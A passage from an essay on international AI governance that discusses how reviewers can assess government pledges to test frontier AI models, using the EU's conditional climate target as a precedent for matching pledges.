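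Reviewers can at least refuse to credit a pledge that only repeats what a country did last year. Last year's results are a better baseline than the government's own forecast, because the government could understate its forecast to make the pledge look generous.

A pledge to carry on as before still has some use. A government can drop an unpublished plan without anyone knowing, but if it pledges six tests and carries out two, the next review will show the shortfall. A rival government also learns something about what to expect. This is much less than a stocktake is supposed to achieve, but two governments that distrust each other might value it.

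Matching pledges could go further. A government could promise to require outside tests of every frontier model if the other host did the same, which would show that it was willing to do more than it would alone. The EU tried this on climate when it committed to cutting emissions by 20 per cent by 2020 and offered 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never moved to the higher target. The word "comparable" left plenty of room for argument about whether others had done enough.

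An AI version would need a more precise condition, such as both countries testing at least 90 per cent of their frontier releases for at least ten working days. Reviewers could then report whether each country had met it, if both governments let them see the records.
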